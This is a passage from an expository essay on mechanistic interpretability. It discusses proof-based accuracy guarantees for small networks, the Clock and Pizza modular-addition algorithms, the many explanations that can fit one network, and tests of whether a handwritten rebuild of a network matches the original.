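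In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda had used representations to explain such networks. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices of two rearrangements gives the matrix of their combination. In this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. Their evidence was that each neuron's weights are built from the matrix entries of a single representation. They did not explain how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

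In 2024, Dashiell Stander and three colleagues instead explained the networks with cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group's elements. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3 form one block. In this account, the network finds the answer by elimination. A neuron's total input is close to zero if the correct answer is in its block. Otherwise the neuron may be active, and if so, it raises the logits of answers outside the block relative to those inside. The researchers supported this account by showing that each neuron's input weights are nearly constant within the blocks and by running a series of experiments on the network's parts.

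Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group can't be divided into useful blocks, so these networks can't be using cosets.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
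| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |

The pattern is the same in both columns. The experiments could have produced evidence against the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it because networks that work differently also pass them.

A proof is a harder test because it has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves open. Many different weights fit the coset account, for instance, and some of them would make a poor network. Wu and colleagues built idealized models from the account by averaging each neuron's weights over the blocks. These models had positive margins, but the possible errors were much larger, so the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. The account also ignores the output biases, which are large in practice, but training networks without them didn't help.

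They do not describe such a program for the representation account, which does not explain the ReLU step. But they report that they could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone.

### Five points and their scores

The new explanation keeps both observations about individual neurons and adds how the neurons work together. In the main example, the representation turns each rearrangement into a rotation or reflection of four-dimensional space that shuffles five evenly spaced points. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, 25 in all. (Other representations shuffle other sets of points, and a trained network combines several such circuits.)

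Each of the five points has a score, which is its position along a direction that the network has learned. The 25 neurons use these scores to compute a logit for each candidate answer z. Starting from z and undoing both x and y leaves some rearrangement of the points, unless z is correct. Up to scale, the logit of z is a constant minus the total drop in score of the points that this rearrangement moves to a lower-scoring place.

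Suppose the scores are 4, 2, 1, −2 and −5. The correct answer loses nothing, because no point moves. If the leftover rearrangement swaps the points with scores 2 and 1, one point drops by 1, so that answer loses 1. If it swaps the highest and lowest points, the answer loses 9. No wrong answer loses less than 1, so the margin is 1.

Changing the input only changes which neuron handles which pair of points. Since the sum covers every pair, the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs, and one run of the idealized model is enough to find it.

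To bound the error, the program calculates the 128 activations in both networks for each input, but not the 120 logits. It multiplies the overall size of the difference in activations by the overall size of the output weights, then adds similar bounds for the differences in output weights and biases. This overstates the error, because some differences cancel, but it avoids most of the computation. The program also compares the networks neuron by neuron, so an idealized model that finds the right answers by a different method would fail.

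The explanation also solves the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one of S₅'s two main four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The common one needs at least 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

### Where the proofs succeeded and failed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The program guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. The advantage should grow for larger groups, because the program's number of steps rises with the square of the group's size instead of the cube. These times exclude the search for the explanation, which the program takes as input.

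The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The networks themselves were almost perfectly accurate, so where the guarantee failed, something had to be missing from the explanation.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the neurons didn't all use the same direction to score the points, so the argument for an equal margin on all inputs didn't apply. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The average guarantee for the 55 networks with neither fault was 91.7%.

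The explanation fits some groups less well. The same faults appeared in 48% of networks trained on S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, and in 78% of those trained on A₅, which contains half the rearrangements in S₅. This is a serious limit for an explanation meant to unify two earlier ones, and tests of accuracy or agreement alone could easily have missed it.

According to Wu and colleagues, a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the proof's assumptions were too pessimistic. The coset account, for example, scored zero even though it describes a real pattern in the weights.

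### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition also left part of the network's computation to be checked by running the network on every input. It describes the waves that enter and leave the ReLU neurons, but not how the neurons turn the input waves into the output waves. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for a related transformer that has 512 neurons, adds modulo 59, and always attends equally to a and b.

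As in the formula for modular addition, each neuron has a main frequency k and a phase φ, and its output phase is twice its input phase. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues noticed that adding up such neurons approximates an integral, which is the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

Here φ goes once around the circle, s is πk(a + b)/p, and t is 2πkc/p, so the right-hand side is the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/p. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width.

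The error can be bounded without running the network. Part of ReLU contributes nothing to the integral. Without that part, the curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from the neuron's phase it differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. For a rectangle of width w centred on the phase, the area is therefore off by at most w²/2. Adding up these limits, plus a small allowance for inexact output phases, takes one pass over the neurons, and the total bounds the error for every a, b and c.

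In the main network, the true error was between 3% and 5% of the average signal, depending on the frequency, while the proven limit was between 48% and 70%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but these limits are more than ten times the true error. They are so high because the proof has to treat the errors of all the rectangles as if they went in the same direction, whereas in the network the errors from a crowded stretch of the circle partly cancel those from a sparse one nearby. The limit also applies only to the neurons' contribution and doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy.

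In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. Yip and colleagues calculated errors for each main frequency in these 100 networks, 358 cases in all. The true error was below 10% in 295 cases, and the median proven limit on the error in those cases was 40%.

They also found that some of the weaker waves that a one-wave rebuild leaves out are useful. Because these transformers treat a and b alike, the signal at each frequency k is multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is close to zero for some pairs (a, b). In about 84% of neurons, the second-strongest wave has twice the main frequency, and it helps most on those pairs.

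### From tiny networks to language models

All the accuracy guarantees described so far are for very small networks. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 weights, and a computer can run the S₅ networks on every input in about two seconds. Researchers therefore learn nothing new about these networks' accuracy from the proofs, but they can use the proofs to grade explanations. A guarantee would be much more useful for large networks, where nobody can check every input, but *Evaluating Explanations* describes scaling the method up to them as an open problem.

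A person has had to write each proof, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a trained network that describes the activations in many layers with a single set of patterns. The proof works through the layers in order. At each layer, it multiplies the bound on the error so far by the most that the layer could amplify an error, then adds the layer's own error. If every layer could triple an error and added 0.1 of its own, the bound would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four. The bound after four layers would be too large for a margin of 5, which can only absorb errors of less than 2.5 per logit.

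The paper tests the method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gives meaningful bounds on the error within a single layer of neurons, but not for the whole model. A large part of the error arises when several patterns affect the same neuron. Penalizing such overlaps during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest pattern's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while increasing the crosscoder's reconstruction error by only 20%. The penalty makes the error in individual parts easier to bound, but hasn't yet led to a useful guarantee for the whole model.

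Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, handle larger models by proving less about them. They study the trained stand-ins that researchers use to interpret language models, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. For a given sentence and versions of it with synonyms swapped in, they prove a limit on how far the stand-in's output can be from the activations it is meant to reproduce. Each proof covers one layer and does not show whether the model's answers are correct.

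In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Ladner and Althoff also searched for bad cases and found larger errors in those layers, so pessimistic proofs don't fully explain the growth. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym.

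Other researchers are working on guarantees for software that finds circuits automatically, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, and treats the small cases as a starting point for alternatives. As one alternative, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. Such an estimate could remain useful in networks with many more layers, but it would not be a guarantee.

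## What a matching rebuild does not establish

Even a proof that a rebuilt network and the original agree on every input wouldn't show that they reach their answers in the same way. A slide rule and a person can both multiply 3 by 4, but the slide rule adds two lengths on logarithmic scales, which is not how most people multiply. The example comes from the philosopher Carl Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). A rebuild by itself is what Craver calls a how-possibly model, which describes parts that could together produce a behaviour, rather than a how-actually model, which describes the parts that do produce it.

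Craver's main case is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which predicted the shape and speed of the electrical pulse that a nerve cell sends. One term, m³h, suggested a mechanism for letting sodium into the cell: three particles have to move into place, each with probability m, and a fourth must not block the way. But Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the success of the equations was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They had chosen the variables to fit their curves, and quite different equations would probably have fitted just as well. The evidence that the mechanism was partly right came later, when biologists isolated the protein channels that let sodium through and found that parts of the equations corresponded to them, though imperfectly.

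Researchers who study neural networks are in a better position, because they can read every weight. But a comparison of outputs makes no use of that access. To get from "the rebuilt network matches" to "the original works this way", a researcher has to assume that:

1. no other algorithm would have matched as well;
2. the match comes from the explanation, and not from fitted numbers or repeated attempts;
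3. whatever the explanation leaves out is also unimportant on untested inputs;
4. the rebuild matches the original network, and not only the task.

Replacing part of a network in place requires the same assumptions. Neuroscientists do something similar when they connect a simulation of one part to a living nervous system. Craver regards this as a way to confirm what the part does, not how it does it.

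### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two types of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed to be the same for every position. Both networks arranged the numbers around circles, one for each frequency, and both learned to add perfectly.

The standard transformer seemed to use Clock, which is Zhong and colleagues' name for the angle-adding algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. The fixed-attention transformer used a different algorithm, Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3 o'clock, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network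 only has to identify the line. Pizza needs only absolute values for this, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, whereas Clock needs multiplication.

For a frequency k, with w = 2πk/59, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in Pizza, which also weakened the signal in Yip and colleagues' transformers, is small when a and b are almost opposite each other. On the clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so Pizza can't distinguish the two sums. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

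A clean-room Clock network would agree with the fixed-attention transformer on all 3,481 sums, just as the lookup table would agree with a network that uses waves. The difference is visible in the logits. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who didn't know about the Pizza formula might have considered 75% a good fit.

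Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two versions of a single method. The neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that the sets have in common. The Chinese Remainder Theorem works like this with exact sets. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A Clock rebuild of a Pizza network is correct at this level but wrong one level down, so a claim that the original "works this way" has to specify how much detail it covers.

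Several of the same researchers later concluded that trained networks don't use Clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each network, they plotted the total inputs to all the neurons of one frequency, for every pair of numbers. In a Clock, the points should form a circle, with one position for each sum. In both networks the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, and hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers also prove that the circle can't arise if each neuron's total is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with phases that follow the same distribution. They call Clock theoretically plausible but say it "does not occur naturally in practice", which would make it a how-possibly model.

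That conclusion may be too broad. Because of the extra factor, a wave in a + b can explain only 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in what a pure Pizza passes on to the output weights. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, such waves explained 93–98%, so that network doesn't look like a pure Pizza. It also had a different modulus and different training.

### Many explanations of one small network

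In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could count the explanations that fit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

In one study, researchers switched off parts of a network in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each sub-network as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 per sub-network on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each. For this they used a stricter test, replacing internal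 values and checking that the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed, in 159 places altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer readings.

XOR is an extreme case, because it has only four inputs and there are only 16 yes-or-no functions of them. An explanation of addition modulo 97 must give the right answer to 9,409 sums, with 97 possible answers to each, which rules out far more rival explanations. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

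Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept either of two explanations that make the same predictions. The choice matters when the explanations predict different effects from a change to the network, as Clock and Pizza do.

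### Fitted numbers and repeated attempts

A rebuild can also match because the researcher has copied the network's weights in another form. Any list of 97 numbers can be written exactly as a constant plus 48 waves, each with its own height and phase. Suppose a researcher explains a modular-addition network by saying that its weights are sums of waves, then measures every height and phase. The rebuild will match exactly, but the same method would also match an untrained network, because it copies as many numbers as the network has weights. Swaroop's recipe avoids this by keeping only four numbers per neuron.

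Repeated attempts at a rebuild can produce a match by chance, and the number of attempts is hard to count. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because it tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of the model's activation patterns on 300 sentences from film reviews still correlated with whether the review was positive.

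A statistical correction removes false findings of this kind, but not patterns that are well above chance and just as strong in a random network. The paper therefore recommends comparing every finding with random networks too. The choice of data and settings can matter as much. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to either can produce very different circuits, and they want researchers to report how stable their results are. For a rebuild, that would mean publishing the score of every version as well as the number of attempts.

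*Evaluating Explanations* offers two standards that apply here. Success on new data should earn more credit than success on data the researcher had already seen, and a good explanation should be hard to vary. The paper scores an explanation by the log probability it gives to the data, minus the explanation's complexity, and calls it hard to vary if no small edit improves the score.

After the program answered 6 for a sequence of seven 4s, a researcher could patch the explanation to read "it counts the copies, except that it answers 6 for seven 4s". This fits the known mistake but predicts no others. Another explanation, "it counts the copies but can't answer more than 6", is no more complicated and correctly predicts the same mistake for seven copies of any other number.

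### Weights that seem to do nothing

Explanations nearly always leave something out, usually on the grounds that removing it barely affects performance. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) measures this effect in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained at Anthropic. The paper calculates the direct connection between every pair of the network's meaningful parts, such as input tokens, features and output tokens, which gives 331 million "virtual weights".

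All these connections pass through the same list of 256 numbers, so they interfere with each other. For example, after the token "IN", the strongest direct connection favours "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. It usually has little effect because other parts of the network outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues estimated each virtual weight's effect on the output probabilities, averaged over 537 million tokens of training text. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. A rebuild that left out those 70% would therefore pass almost any test on ordinary text.

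But this measure depends on the text. If two parts are never active together in the training data, the connection between them counts as ineffective however large it is. The connection might still change the answer on an unusual prompt, or after someone edits the parts that normally outweigh it. The researchers tested the reduced network on held-out text from the same collection, so their test can't rule this out. In a random sample, almost half of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, most of them only slightly, so the weaker connections are not all noise. The handwritten curve detectors' trouble with colour and texture may have a similar cause, since they too left out many small weights.

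### Right for the task but not for the network

In the comments on *Teaser*, a blog post about setting transformer weights by hand, one reader describes doing the same for a network that had to find its way around a grid. The handwritten network always chose the best move, but training produced a very different algorithm. This was partly because the reader only needed the best move to score highest, so the handwritten network's scores were often almost equal, whereas training pushed them apart. An error of 0.02 can change the choice between moves that score 1.00 and 0.99, but not between moves that score 1.00 and 0.50.

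This is an anecdote with no data, but the reason behind it is general. A person who writes weights by hand is usually trying to get the right answers, not to reproduce the original network's mistakes. Swaroop's rebuilds of networks that could barely add show how much a rebuild can differ from the original. The difference is easier to miss when the original is more accurate, because two nearly perfect networks agree on almost every input.

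### What the method has in its favour

A clean-room rebuild is hard to get right by luck if the task has many inputs and the researcher didn't keep adjusting the weights until they worked. A successful rebuild shows that the explanation could work, but it doesn't rule out a rival explanation that also works.

As with the curve detectors, the argument is stronger if the researcher first found the pattern in the original network's weights, since it would be odd for a network to contain a pattern that is sufficient for the task and not use it. But finding the pattern there doesn't prove that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks with several pathways that are each sufficient, so that removing one changes little. The researcher should therefore remove the pattern from the original and see whether performance collapses, as it did when Nanda and colleagues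 removed the ten directions from their transformer.

Rebuilding also exposes steps that a verbal explanation skips. Craver warns that filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can make a gap in an explanation look like part of the mechanism. For example, nobody can calculate a weight from "The neurons process the two waves into a wave for the sum", even though it sounds complete. Rebuilding won't expose the gap if the researcher fits the missing step to the original network, or if a language model fills it in from general knowledge.

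A failed rebuild can be strong evidence against an explanation if the explanation specifies everything the rebuild needs. Swaroop's tanh rebuilds, for example, probably failed because the recipe left out the biases, even though the original networks did contain waves. The fault may therefore lie in the explanation, the builder's own choices, or both, and a failure is strong evidence against the explanation only when other reasonable choices fail too.

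### Stronger checks

Checking whether a rebuild makes the same mistakes as the original is a good way to tell whether it matches the network or only the task. Suppose the original gets 50 sums modulo 97 wrong. If the rebuild also got all 50 wrong, but for unrelated reasons, it would give the same wrong answer about once in 96 cases, so we would expect at most one match. Ten matches would be hard to explain as coincidence, though they could occur if both networks tend to be off by one.

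By-products can serve the same purpose. When a sodium channel opens, a tiny amount of charge moves across the cell membrane. This movement seems to have no role in the nerve's signals, but Craver points out that any correct account of the channel has to explain it. The harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" is a by-product of squeezing many connections through 256 numbers. Similar connections should appear in a rebuild with the same bottleneck, but not in one that stores each connection separately.

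If the original makes no mistakes, a researcher can make the same edit in both networks and compare the effects. When Zhong and colleagues cut the fixed-attention transformer down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between a and b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm when the two numbers are almost opposite on the circle. A Clock rebuild cut down in the same way would not have this weakness, so the edit reveals a difference that does not show when the networks are intact. One kind of edit may not be enough, though, since both XOR algorithms passed a test based on replacing internal values.

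To test whether a rebuild's success depends on numbers copied from the original network, a researcher can count them and then replace them with random numbers of the same kind. If the rebuild performs just as well, its success is not evidence that the copied numbers captured anything specific to the original. The researcher can also run the whole rebuilding procedure on other networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising all the weights, randomising a single block of layers, or using a network saved partway through training. Randomising one block shows whether the procedure depends on what that block learned.

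The most useful inputs for testing the parts an explanation leaves out are those on which these parts should matter most. A researcher who has discarded a set of weights still knows their values and can search for inputs that maximize their combined effect. If the rebuilt and original networks still agree on those inputs, the researcher has much better reason to call the discarded weights unimportant.

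Finally, a researcher can also build the rival explanation and test it the same way. The Clock formula's 75% looks poor only when compared with Pizza's 99%. But researchers can only test rivals that someone has thought of. Nobody had described Pizza when Nanda and colleagues published their account of modular addition. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have since found networks whose neurons arrange the inputs on a doughnut-shaped surface, a possibility they say no earlier work had identified.
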